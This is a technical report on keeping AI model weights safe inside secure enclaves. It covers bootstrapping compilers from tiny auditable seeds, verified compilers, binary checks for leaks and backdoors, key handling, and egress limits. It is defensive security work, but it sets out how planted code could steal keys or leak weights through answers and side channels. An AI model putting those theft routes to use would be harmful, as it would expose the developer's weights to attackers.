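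The source of hex0 lists the program's bytes as hexadecimal digits, with comments explaining them. Anyone can delete the comments, convert the digits with a standard tool and compare the result with the seed, which is why Guix counts the binary as source code. Hex0 can also compile its own source and reproduce itself, but a seed with a trusting-trust implant would pass that test too. Comparing the digits with the bytes is better evidence because it does not involve running the seed. A reader can repeat the comparison on several unrelated computers or on paper.

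The developers wrote each later tool in a language that an earlier tool can translate. The table gives the main steps on x86 processors.

| Tool | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Labels, so that programmers need not count the length of each jump |
| M0 | Names for instructions in place of digits |
| cc_x86 | A compiler for a small part of C, written in assembly language |
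| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C, written in C |
| GNU Mes 0.24.2 | An interpreter for the language Scheme, in about 5,000 lines of simple C, with a C compiler written in Scheme |
| Tiny C, with 31 patches | A C compiler good enough for old GNU tools |
| GCC 2.95.3, with an old GNU linker and C library | A full C compiler |
| GCC 4.9.4 | A C++ compiler, which newer versions of GCC require |

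The 357-byte figure leaves out a 25 MiB ready-made copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, which Guix used to run the first builds. Guile also ran Gash, a shell written in Scheme that replaced Bash. An altered Guile could change the files that the early stages produce, much as the altered strip did on NixOS, and the copy is too large to check by hand. The developers acknowledged this in 2023 and were trying to make Gash run on Mes. Even if that worked, Guix would still have needed Guile to drive the builds.

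### Attacks that a small seed prevents

In the NixOS experiment, the implant started in a prebuilt copy of strip. A full-source bootstrap has no prebuilt strip, linker or C compiler to alter. An attacker would have to hide the implant in hex0, where anyone can compare a few hundred bytes with a published listing, or in source code, which reviewers can at least read.

A small readable seed protects only a toolchain that was actually built from it, so an independent rebuilder still has to start from the seed and compare the finished tools.

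A compiler built from the seed is also a good second compiler for diverse double-compiling, because it was built without any ordinary compiler. If the test passes, the team can keep using its usual GCC binary. Malka and colleagues mention Camlboot, a project that combines the two methods. It builds the OCaml compiler from source through a series of simple implementations and checks the result by diverse double-compiling.

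### The kernel, the sources and the recipes

Hex0 needs a processor and usually a running Linux kernel, and an altered kernel could change any file as a program reads it. Guix listed the kernel among its unsolved problems in 2023. A team can reduce this risk by repeating the bootstrap on machines with different processors and independently obtained kernels and comparing the results.

Somebody also has to read the source code, and the later stages have far more than anyone will review. GCC 2.95.3 dates from 2001, so old copies are easy to find and an attacker today can hardly change them all. The 31 patches to Tiny C are newer and much shorter than GCC, so a reviewer with limited time should start with them, Mes and the tools below Mes.

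Early stages may also have to use release archives with ready-made configure scripts, as NixOS did for xz. Jia Tan hid the xz-utils trigger among files of this kind. Archives in the xz format are also hard to unpack so early, so Guix's developers welcome GNU Sed's return to gzip.

Each package has a recipe that names its source and the commands that build it. Anyone who can change the recipes could substitute altered source or reintroduce a prebuilt binary partway through the chain, without changing the 357-byte seed. A team can configure its build system to reject any downloaded compiled program other than the seed and a short list of exceptions. That check would not catch a disguised payload like the one in xz-utils, so recipe changes still need two reviewers.

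### The NixOS seed in 2026

The seed that Malka and colleagues attacked contained roughly twenty programs. On 28 January 2026, NixOS's developers merged a change that starts the x86 toolchain from hex0 instead. According to *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), the log of a developers' chat room, the old archives of prebuilt tools are gone on those platforms. A developer there says the bootstrap still has to trust the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, some program that does the work of Nix, and the seed.

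The change still had to go through NixOS's staging process before it reached users. One public copy of NixOS's package collection still lists prebuilt seeds for x86 in its build definition, though that copy may be out of date. An enclave team that uses Nix should therefore check the revision it has pinned.

On 64-bit ARM, NixOS still had a ready-made seed. An inference image may well need this seed, because NVIDIA sells some of its GPUs together with its own ARM processors. The NixOS developer Ross updated the seed to an archive that the project's build server had produced on 23 January. Under instructions merged by another developer, Čunát, maintainers are to upload a new seed, download it again and compare its hash with the one in the proposed change. This check would reveal damage or tampering during the upload, but it would miss a compromised build server, which would supply a bad archive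 with a matching hash.

NixOS also builds each new seed from its existing packages, so an implant in the current seed could pass into the next one. Building the ARM tools on an x86 machine whose own toolchain was built up from hex0 would avoid the ready-made ARM seed, if the team can get the cross-build to work.

A student's bachelor's thesis had already gone further. Its chain, presented in the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, also builds the Nix program. It uses live-bootstrap, a separate project that starts from a similar seed. Live-bootstrap could produce only 32-bit programs, so the chain first builds a 32-bit Nix, then starts a 64-bit kernel and replaces Nix with a 64-bit version.

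Someone in the thread tried to repeat it and got as far as a running Linux system before a checksum failed. The student had moved one download to another site, which changed the archive's hash. Independent attempts like this are useful even when they fail for a harmless reason, because the next person can then tell a real alteration from a known fault.

### StageX and Turnkey's enclave builds

StageX is a Linux distribution for people who build container images and enclaves. In *Reproducible builds made easy*, Brousseau explains why Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys in enclaves, helped fund it. Turnkey first used Debian containers, but its engineers had to archive, hash and sign hundreds of package files for each project, and Debian's Rust compiler was too old for their needs.

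StageX begins with a 190-byte version of hex0 and follows the same path as Guix to GCC. It distributes each package as a container image, and build recipes refer to these images by hash. Each package's recipe downloads the source and checks its hash in one step, then compiles it in a second step without network access. Turnkey says it uses StageX for all its builds. Arko and Asad's Kettle, which runs builds inside an enclave, also uses it.

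Brousseau compares who signs the packages in several distributions:

| Distribution | Who signs a package | Built from a small seed |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | One person | No |
| NixOS | One automated key | Partly, before the 2026 change |
| Guix | At least one person | Yes |
| StageX | At least two people | Yes |

Requiring two signatures should stop one dishonest maintainer, or someone with one stolen key, from releasing an altered package. The protection is strongest if both signers rebuild the package first, and Brousseau asks volunteers with powerful computers to build and co-sign new packages. But he describes no rule that the two signers must work for different employers. Distrust, the security company whose co-founder Lance Vick started StageX, says its staff are still the project's main maintainers, so two colleagues there could be enough to meet the minimum. A laboratory that depends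 on StageX can rebuild the packages it uses and require its own signature as well.

Brousseau also says that StageX is 100% reproducible, compared with 90% to 96% for Debian, NixOS and Guix. The figure comes from Turnkey, which helped fund StageX, and StageX has far fewer packages to reproduce than the other three. The difference between a 190-byte and a 357-byte seed matters little to a buyer, because StageX needs a program such as Docker to run its builds, and Docker is much larger than either seed.

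### EnclaveOS

With EnclaveOS, Distrust tries to extend this to the operating system inside the enclave. Distrust describes EnclaveOS as a minimal Linux system built entirely with StageX. The design puts sensitive code in a virtual machine without a network connection, and a second virtual machine handles the network. The program that starts the system is only about 500 lines of Rust.

The current version of EnclaveOS is a proof of concept that supports only AWS Nitro enclaves. Turnkey and the blockchain company Mysten Labs have adapted the approach for their own production systems, QuorumOS and Nautilus. Distrust tells users to verify EnclaveOS builds themselves, but does not state a fixed number of parties that must reproduce a release.

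The company Distrust claims that EnclaveOS is significantly harder to break than the alternatives, but it reports no test of this and cites no outside audit. Brousseau cites no audit of StageX either. A laboratory that wants to rely on them should commission an outside audit that covers the build recipes and signing rules as well as the code.

The planned versions would check attestations from several kinds of hardware and trust them only if they agree. Distrust concedes that this protects integrity but not secrets already on a compromised processor, which would include decrypted weights.

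### Old compilers and missing languages

Building from a small seed requires compilers that most developers stopped using long ago. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, so the chain must include an older version written in C. Building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. These old versions don't support newer processors. GCC 2.95.3 cannot produce code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and the first GCC version that can requires a C++ compiler to build, so Guix's contributors had to add RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5 themselves.

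Rust is harder because each version normally needs the one before it. A separate compiler written in C++, mrustc, can start the chain. In January 2026, developers in *Nixpkgs Stdenv* said that mrustc could build Rust 1.74, which left about 20 versions to compile before the latest one. Rust releases a version every six weeks, so the chain grows by eight or nine steps a year unless mrustc catches up. mrustc is mostly one person's work. Brousseau writes that Guix and Nix had both taken this route, but NixOS's developers said in January that they still started both Rust and Go from prebuilt binaries.

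The NixOS developers gave rebuild time as the reason for Rust. A change near the bottom of the chain forces a rebuild of everything above it, and NixOS rebuilds often. An enclave team can keep the same toolchain for months, so it would need to rebuild it much less often. Go is easier to bootstrap. Brousseau needed only three versions of Go to get back to GCC, and the NixOS developers expected that chain to grow by about one version a year.

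Guix has continued to fill such gaps, adding a fully bootstrapped Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET, in December 2024. Desde Linux's *GNU Guix 1.5 arrives with support for RISC-V, GNU Hurd, and more* reports that the latest release also builds the Zig compiler from source and has experimental support for RISC-V. Version 1.5 took three years, but Guix now plans yearly releases, according to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*.

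Debian has concentrated on reproducible builds and still compiles its compilers with binaries from its own archive. The Bootstrappable Builds project remains a loose group of volunteers. Its chat channel had grown from two people to about a hundred by 2023, which is still small given how much other software could depend on the work.

### How far the method reaches in an inference image

On x86, a team can build GCC, the C library, the basic utilities and the Python interpreter from a small seed, then use that GCC to compile the enclave's Linux kernel. The tokeniser is often partly written in Rust, so building it requires the long bootstrap chain through mrustc. GCC can also compile PyTorch's own C++ code and LLVM, which Triton uses to generate GPU code.

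Some packages are too difficult to build even though their source is public. According to the version 26.11 release notes in the *Nixpkgs Manual*, NixOS removed its source build of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, because it had been broken for years, and users now get a prebuilt binary. The same notes list the opposite change for the PDF library pdfium, which NixOS now compiles instead of downloading. Whether a package can be built from source depends a good deal on whether anyone keeps its build working.

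The team cannot build NVIDIA's closed compiler, CUDA libraries and firmware from the seed, and these can still expose the weights however carefully the team built everything else. Building from a small seed therefore best protects a separate program that receives the key and never loads CUDA. Go can be built from GCC in a few steps, which is another reason to write that program in Go. For the rest of the image, the team can record every file that did not come from the seed, with its supplier and hash, and have someone inspect those binaries directly.

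## Checking the compiled binary instead of trusting the compiler

Building a compiler from a readable seed, or testing it by diverse double-compiling, gives a team good reason to trust it. The team can also check the compiled binary. A strict enough check will reject a binary if the compiler has added a leak, so a subverted compiler matters much less. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What goes in | What success proves | What the team still has to trust |
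|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Source code | The output does only what the source allows | The definition of the language, the proof checker and usually the compiler's own binary |
| Translation validation | Source code and one finished binary | That binary does only what its source allows | The checking tools and a formal model of the processor |
| Confidentiality checking | A binary, usually with a list of secrets and permitted outputs | No secret reaches any other output | The list, the checking tools, the processor and the absence of side channels |
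| Comparison and search | One binary, or two versions of it | Nothing, though it can point to suspicious code | The judgement of the analyst or model |

### Verified compilers

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that when it compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the resulting assembly code can do only what the source allows. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

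Testing supports CompCert's correctness proof. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, cites a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers and found 325 new defects. Five were in CompCert, all in the front end, which reads the source text and was outside the proof. CompCert was the only compiler in whose code generator they could find no defects. The proof covers the kind of simplification that Clang got wrong in the 2015 sudo patch, so an attacker would have to look for a bug in the unproved parts.

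CompCert does not solve the trusting-trust problem. The proof covers the compiler's source, which the developers convert to OCaml and compile with the ordinary OCaml compiler, so an implant in that compiler could alter CompCert's binary. CompCert also leaves assembling and linking to standard tools, so the proof does not cover an implant in the linker or strip.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language close to Standard ML, closes most of this gap. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function, *c*, in the proof checker HOL4, and proved that *c* translates every program correctly, except that the output may stop early if it runs out of memory. They also produced source code *s* in the CakeML language, with a proof that *s* computes *c*. Then they worked out *c*(*s*) inside HOL4 by applying the definitions step by step, much as one would on paper. This gave them a sequence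 of bytes, *B*, and a theorem:

*B* = *c*(*s*)

Since *c* translates correctly, *B* does what *s* says, and *s* computes *c*. The bytes are therefore a correct CakeML compiler.

No CakeML binary compiled *B*, so *B* could not have inherited a trusting-trust implant from an older one. The theorem also establishes more than diverse double-compiling does, because reviewers can read the shorter definitions of the language and the processor instead of the compiler's source.

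This method still requires some trust in a compiler, because an ordinary one built the software that runs HOL4. An implant in that software would have to recognise this calculation and falsify it, or make HOL4 accept a false theorem. Repeating the work with a copy of HOL4 built by another compiler would make an undetected implant very unlikely. The main drawback for an enclave team is having to write the program in CakeML, which is feasible for a small key-handling program but impractical for software as large as PyTorch.

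### Proving one compilation correct: seL4

Translation validation checks one compilation after it has happened. In 2013, Sewell and colleagues applied it to seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers had already proved that its C code meets its specification. They extended that proof from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 machine instructions that an unmodified copy of GCC 4.5.1 produced from them. Bauer and colleagues still called translation validation a research problem in 2015.

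1. A parser turns the C code into a formal description of what each function does.
2. A decompiler turns each function in the binary into a formula for its effect, using a detailed model of the ARM processor, and proves that the formula is right.
3. Further tools translate both descriptions into one simple language, in which a function is a graph of steps and branches.
4. Automated solvers check, one function at a time, that the binary's graph does only what the source's graph allows.

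At GCC's lowest level of optimisation, the check succeeded for every function that the earlier proof covered. At the next level, which seL4 normally uses, it succeeded for the vast majority of functions without loops. Compiling at the lowest level instead makes the kernel's system calls 15% to 20% slower.

The team does not have to trust GCC, because the two graphs would not match if GCC contained an implant that altered one of these functions. Even a mistake in the C parser does no harm, because the earlier proof about seL4 starts from the same parser output. The researchers had also tried CompCert on seL4 but found the result unsatisfactory, because CompCert's proof might interpret C differently from seL4's in places, so the two proofs might not combine into an unbroken guarantee.

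The result still depends on the ARM model, the solvers and the program that loads the binary. It also leaves out about 600 lines of assembly code and some of the code that controls the hardware directly. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) presents early work on repeating the solvers' part in a more dependable proof checker. *Proving compilation correctness*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, mentions a later toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

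An enclave team would find the preparation harder than the check. The method assumes that the C code has no undefined behavior, such as signed integer overflow. seL4's earlier proof, which is more than 200,000 lines long, had already established this. A team with a few thousand lines of ordinary C would have to establish it for its own code, and would probably need to hire specialists.

### Following a secret through machine code

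A correct translation of leaky source still leaks. Confidentiality checking ignores the source and asks whether a secret in the binary can reach an output. Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues (2015), in *Moat*, built a tool that does this for enclaves on Intel's SGX. The user supplies the enclave's machine code, the places where secrets appear and the outputs that may depend on them. Moat labels every register and every byte of memory as secret or public, and updates the labels at each instruction by a few rules:

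- A copy takes the label of the original.
- A computed value is secret if any of its inputs is secret.
- A value written after a branch that depends on a secret is also secret, because it reveals which way the branch went.
- Anything written outside the enclave must be public or on the approved list.

The host controls all memory outside the enclave, so Moat assumes that an attacker may change any of it between any two instructions.

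The researchers' main example, simplified in the table, is an enclave that receives a secret from a bank, encrypts it and gives the ciphertext to the host to store.

| Step | What the program does | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets a 16-byte key from the processor | The key is secret |
| 2 | Encrypts the bank's secret with the key, and stores 64 bytes of ciphertext from address *a* onwards | The ciphertext is secret, but it is on the approved list |
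| 3 | Reads a length, *n*, from memory outside the enclave | *n* is public, and the attacker may have chosen it |
| 4 | Copies *n* bytes, starting at *a*, to memory outside the enclave | Every copied byte must be public or approved |

At step 4, Moat has to prove the following for every *n* that the attacker could choose:

for all *i* with *a* ≤ *i* < *a* + *n*, byte *i* is public or approved

If *n* is 64, the copy stays within the ciphertext. If *n* is large enough, the copy runs past the ciphertext into other data, including the key. A solver finds such a value, and Moat reports it as an example of the leak. If the programmer replaces *n* with the constant 64, the check passes. Moat examines only the machine code, so it would report the same leak if a subverted compiler had inserted the bad length.

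Moat can't check whether the encryption makes the ciphertext safe to publish. The researchers proved that it does with ProVerif, a separate tool for cryptographic protocols, and then put the ciphertext on the approved list. Someone who can edit that list can allow a leak, so changes to it need the same two approvals as changes to the code.

Moat checked four programs of 147 to 575 instructions, not counting the cryptographic library, which it assumes is correct. The proofs took 3.2 to 55 seconds. Proof time seems to grow faster than program size, since the program with 575 instructions took seven times as long as one with 251. Moat also assumes that the enclave runs a single thread and that an attacker cannot divert the program to unintended instructions. It ignores side channels, such as running time and the pattern of memory accesses.

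### Checking larger programs with a small verifier

Checking larger programs requires a simpler property. *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (Sinha, Costa and colleagues, 2016) divides the enclave into an application and a small library, and treats all of the application's memory as secret. The application may perform any computation, but only the library may write outside the enclave, and it encrypts whatever it sends.

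A compiler adds checks to the application's risky instructions, such as writes through pointers. A verifier called /CONFIDENTIAL then examines the machine code to confirm that these checks prevent the application from writing outside its own memory, reading the library's keys, overwriting return addresses, or entering the library except at its official entry points. The verifier needs no annotations and checks one function at a time, so it can handle much larger programs than Moat can. The researchers tested it on real data-processing jobs and left the proof of the library itself to later work.

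They do not trust the compiler or the application, which may include outside packages that deliberately try to leak secrets. That assumption covers packages like the malicious versions of LiteLLM. But encryption protects data only from people who lack the key. In their examples, the recipient is another trusted part of the same service. An inference server instead sends its answers to customers who can decrypt them, one of whom may be working with the saboteur.

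*CONFLLVM* (Brahmakshatriya, Garg and colleagues, 2017) describes a compiler for programs that handle both private and public data. The programmer marks private data in the C source. The compiler works out which other values depend on that data, keeps private and public data in separate regions of memory, and adds instructions that check which region each pointer refers to. A small trusted part of the program handles input, output and encryption.

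A separate program, ConfVerify, then checks the binary. It has about 1,500 lines, plus a standard disassembler, while the compiler, ConfLLVM, has about 5 million. ConfVerify rejects any binary that it cannot disassemble, that lacks a required check or that makes a system call directly from the untrusted part. The team's threat model can therefore include an attacker who controls the compiler. ConfVerify also caught ordinary bugs in ConfLLVM during development. Any security team could read 1,500 lines closely and write a second verifier to compare with the first.

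Adapting existing programs took little work. The researchers compiled 124,001 lines of the web server NGINX after changing or adding 160, and wrote another 138 lines for the trusted part. They also compiled 300,000 lines of the directory server OpenLDAP, which then handled 9% to 13% fewer requests per second. On standard benchmarks, the average slowdown was 12%. The worst case was 74% with a version that uses MPX, a feature of some Intel processors, and 24.5% with a version that uses memory segments.

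Their closest case to model inference is an image classifier running in an SGX enclave. It has about 36,000 lines of code, including the machine-learning library Torch. They treated the network's parameters and the user's image as private. Private data could leave the enclave only through a small function that reported the class. Each image took 27% longer to classify, but a compiler bug forced them to turn off optimisation for two files, so the true slowdown is probably smaller.

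Three features of the experiment would not carry over to a large language model. ConfLLVM supports only C, whereas inference software is mostly Python, C++ and GPU code. The faster version allows just 4 gigabytes of private memory, which is too little for most large models, and Intel no longer includes MPX in new processors. The most important difference is the size of the answer. The classifier chose among ten classes, so each answer carried at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. A language model's answer can carry thousands of bits and always depends on the weights, so the function that releases it would have to limit how much information it lets out.

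Brahmakshatriya and colleagues exclude side channels, as do both other projects. This is reasonable if the danger is a careless bug, which will rarely leak much data through timing, but not if it is an insider, who can deliberately use a channel that the verifier doesn't check. A team that relies on any of these checks still has to control when the enclave sends data and how long its messages are.

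### Comparing binaries and searching them for backdoors

Nobody can prove much about a closed library or a program of several million lines, but an analyst can still look for code that has no reason to be there. Comparing a new version with the previous one narrows the search. Every function that changed in the binary should correspond to a change in the source or the tools, and the analyst can investigate any that don't. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the older version.

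*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* describes an automated way to compare two versions of a binary. A program matches the functions of the two versions and discards those that have not changed. A language model then summarises each remaining function and rates it from 0 to 10, by how sensitive its actions are and how much harm they could do. Finally, a model reads the five or ten highest-rated functions and decides whether the update is malicious.

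The researchers tested it on 98 updates to six open-source programs, using a clean copy of each update and three copies with different malware, for a total of 392 comparisons. With GPT-5 mini, the system found 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, or 4%. The share of correct alarms was so high because three-quarters of the updates were malicious. If one update in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

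An enclave team that examines 50 updated components a month could tolerate two false alarms. Missing more than a third of the malicious updates is a bigger problem, particularly since the malware was ransomware, a remote-control program and a tool for flooding servers, which all behave very differently from the programs that contained them. A few added instructions that copy weights into a permitted output would presumably be harder to notice. The system did worse on OpenSSL, where it found 60% of the malicious updates and one alarm in ten was false. The researchers suspect that legitimate cryptographic code looks sensitive, which could also make a key-handling program difficult to check.

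In the xz-utils test, GPT-5 identified the backdoor and GPT-5 mini missed it in its own summaries, but both models ranked the malicious functions among the five most sensitive of the 79 in the comparison. A person who read the summaries of those five functions might have recognised the backdoor, so a team should send the highest-rated functions to an analyst even when the model does not flag them as malicious.

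Searching a single binary is harder because there is no earlier version to compare it with. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in several open-source network programs and removed the function names from the binaries. They gave AI agents free reverse-engineering tools, including Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something like C. To succeed, an agent usually had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor.

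The results on the project's page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, vary a lot between models and settings.

| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, default setting | 9% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 18% | Not given |

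Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. Across all models, 28% of the attempts on clean binaries produced a false alarm. GPT-5.2-Codex's false-alarm rate of 0% is encouraging but uncertain, since the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even zero false alarms on 20 clean binaries would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. These models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do much better, but GPT-5.4's low score shows that newer models are not always better.

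Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled analyst could find these backdoors fairly easily. One of them, in the network program dnsmasq, ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of packet. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and the command it called, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and never checked where the command came from. Telling it to trace the source of every such command might have prevented that mistake. The equivalent instruction for weights would be to trace all data that leaves the program back to its origin, as Moat does by rule.

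They also suggest that a practical malware detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. That makes sense for a product that scans everybody's software, but an enclave team can tolerate a much higher rate because it examines only a few hundred files, most of which rarely change, and a person can review dozens of alarms. The team can also run several models on each file and test the models with planted backdoors, as it would test its reviewers.

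### Dividing an enclave program into checked and unchecked parts

The methods that prove the most work on the smallest programs. The table gives a rough judgement of each for two cases.

| Method | A key-handling program of a few thousand lines | A full inference stack |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert or CakeML | Practical, if the team writes it in C or CakeML | Not practical, because of Python, C++ and GPU code |
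| Translation validation | Possible with specialists, as seL4 shows | Not practical |
| Tracking individual secrets, as in Moat | Possible for the most sensitive few hundred instructions | Not practical |
| Confinement with a separate verifier | Practical for C | Possible for the parts written in C |
| Comparison and search | Practical, and an analyst can read every changed function | Possible, but likely to miss a good deal |

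This suggests splitting the enclave program, as both Sinha and colleagues and Brahmakshatriya and colleagues do. If the small part only receives the key and decrypts the weights, checking it achieves little, because the inference engine then holds the weights and can send them out itself. The small part also has to control every way out of the enclave. It would receive requests, pass them to the engine and release the answers, while the engine would have no network access, no shared memory with the host and no write access to the host's disk.

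The team can then leave the engine largely unchecked. A malicious package inside it could still read the weights, but could leak them only through the answers or side channels. Strict confinement would have stopped the code in the LiteLLM attacks from contacting the attackers.

The engine has to be confined. ConfLLVM and /CONFIDENTIAL confine code with checks inside the program, but using them here would mean recompiling PyTorch with a compiler that does not yet support it. Running the engine in its own virtual machine avoids the recompiling but requires trusting the software that separates the machines. EnclaveOS divides its work this way, and Sewell and colleagues note that seL4 can also run Linux systems side by side. However, their proof about the seL4 binary was for 32-bit ARM, while inference servers mostly use 64-bit x86 or ARM processors, so a laboratory could not simply reuse it.

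The GPU needs separate treatment because none of these verifiers examines GPU code, and a GPU can usually read and write memory outside its own chip. The small part would have to limit the GPU to the engine's memory and prevent the engine from changing that limit. NVIDIA's driver normally configures the GPU's memory access and is far too large to prove correct, so the team would have to trust it or rely on restrictions that the processor enforces. Code that the engine compiles after launch is less of a problem under this design, because the confinement does not depend on what the engine runs.

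Writing the small part in Go makes reproducible builds easy and requires only a short bootstrap chain, but CompCert cannot compile Go. Grabowski and colleagues also had to leave Go programs out of their benchmark because the free tools failed on them. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte web server written in Go and still gave wrong results, while IDA Pro, a commercial tool, loaded it correctly in five minutes. A team that wants proofs about the binary should write the small part in C and accept the extra work of avoiding memory errors. If nobody on the team can produce such proofs, Go is probably the better choice, and the team should buy a commercial decompiler to inspect the binary.

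## Limiting what subverted enclave code can send out

Malicious code from a package or an altered build tool may get past every earlier check and run inside the inference engine. Even if the engine is confined, the code can leak weights through the engine's answers or through side channels such as timing. The damage depends on how many bits the attacker needs and how fast the engine can send them.

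A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A strong encryption key has 256.

| What leaves the enclave | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second | At 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 93 days | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| One 256-bit key | Under a millisecond | A quarter of a second | About four minutes |

A thief who accepts a rougher copy, with four bits per parameter, halves the times in the first row. A thief can also split the weights across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. A limit therefore has to cover everything that leaves a facility, not just the flow from each machine.

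In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) assumes that the large size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Large size helps the defender only if the thief has to move the weights out through a monitored connection.

### Why a stolen key can be enough

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the attestation it sends to the key service. The service checks the attestation and sends back the weight key, encrypted with that public key. From then on, the enclave program holds the weight key in its memory.

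The same guide assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It allows weaker security for that storage because the file is useless without the key. An attacker who has already copied the file needs only the 256-bit key from the enclave, which is about 31 billion times smaller than the weights. The key is the size of 32 characters of plain text, so any rate limit that lets the server answer customers would also let the key out.

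The encrypted file is as large as the model, so copying it also takes 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A developer can make theft slow again by putting every encrypted copy behind the same egress limit (a limit on outgoing data) as the enclaves. This fails if even one copy is in ordinary cloud storage or an old backup. It is also impossible when the developer installs the model on a customer's own servers, because the customer has the encrypted file from the start.

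If a program on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, the host could record that traffic, so the key for this connection would be another small secret as valuable as the weight key. A team should list every key that protects the weights anywhere, including between two chips.

### Changing the key afterwards

If an attacker has a key and a copy of the file it opens, the developer can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but the attacker can still open the stolen copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could steal the encrypted weights first and wait years for a way to decrypt them, which they call "harvest now, decrypt later."

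Changing a key doesn't always protect the current weights file. Many systems use envelope encryption, where a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, held by the key service, encrypts the data key. If the team replaces only the second key, a leaked data key still decrypts the file. The team has to re-encrypt the whole file with a new data key.

Regularly re-encrypting the model with a new key and deleting the old files, before any leak, helps somewhat. If a team does this monthly, an attacker who obtains June's key also needs June's file. After discovering a bad enclave image, the team also has to remove its measurement from the key service's approved list. Otherwise, the guide warns, an attacker could restart the retired enclave and collect the new key.

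### Keeping the key away from the inference engine

A better defense is to keep the key away from the code most likely to be subverted. One version of the reference design does this by allowing only the accelerator to decrypt the weights. The accelerator either creates the key itself or receives it after producing its own attestation. Whether planted GPU code could read the key depends on the chip, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer.

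The other way is to give the key only to the small, checked part of a divided enclave program. Separating this component from the engine takes more than putting the key in a different process:

- The engine must not be able to read the component's memory, even if it takes over the operating system they share. Separate virtual machines are safer for this reason.
- The engine must not be able to request the key itself. An attestation normally describes the whole enclave, so the key service may not be able to tell which program inside it is asking. Only the small component should be able to request an attestation that the service accepts.
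- The component has to hold the keys for the connection to the GPU as well, if the host can record that connection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also discuss running the key service inside the enclave. They read RAND as effectively requiring this for models that must withstand the most capable state hackers. Running it there keeps the key from the cloud provider, but could also bring the key closer to a malicious package. A team that does this still has to separate the key service from the engine.

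For particularly risky models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Planted code that found a way to request the key would then have few chances to do so. Someone can also check the service's log against the list of planned server starts and investigate any key release that doesn't match one.

Encrypting parts of the model under separate keys does little to slow theft unless the parts are very small. With one key per gigabyte, a one-terabyte model has 1,000 keys, which planted code could send out in about four minutes at 1 kilobit a second. With one key per megabyte, it would need three days. With one key per kilobyte, it would need eight years, but the enclave would have to receive 32 gigabytes of keys. If those keys arrive over one encrypted connection, an attacker who has recorded the traffic needs only that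 connection's key. If the enclave derives them all from a master key, planted code can steal the master key. Splitting keys is worthwhile when different machines hold different parts of the model and the attacker controls only some of them, but it helps much less when every machine runs the same subverted image.

Once the engine cannot access any of these keys, the thief has to take the weights themselves, and the times in the first row of the table apply again.

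### Bandwidth limits in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the environments that hold its model weights. The limits were part of ASL-3, its standard for protecting models that might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its security systems can block a connection when they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expects to lower them until even an attacker who had seriously compromised its systems would struggle to take the weights before being detected.

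Anthropic published no rate for its egress limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The report lists attacks on software dependencies and build systems as threats it considered, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers, who seem the most likely to plant code in an enclave. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving the egress limits and its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

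The 2025 report also raised the possibility of moving weights to networks with no outside connection. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not concentrated on matching physical security. It said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The public roadmap, from which Anthropic has removed some details, does not give the current state of the bandwidth limits.

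The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the service legitimately sends. Text needs little bandwidth. At four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. A large service needs far more. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends a terabyte a day, or about 93 megabits a second. If planted code could use all of that traffic, it could send out a one-terabyte model in a day. RAND points out that commercial models have to stay available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them.

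Network equipment outside the enclave should enforce the limit on outgoing data, and the people who run that equipment should not be able to approve enclave code. A limit built into the enclave image would come from the same build that the attacker has subverted.

### Checking answers for hidden data

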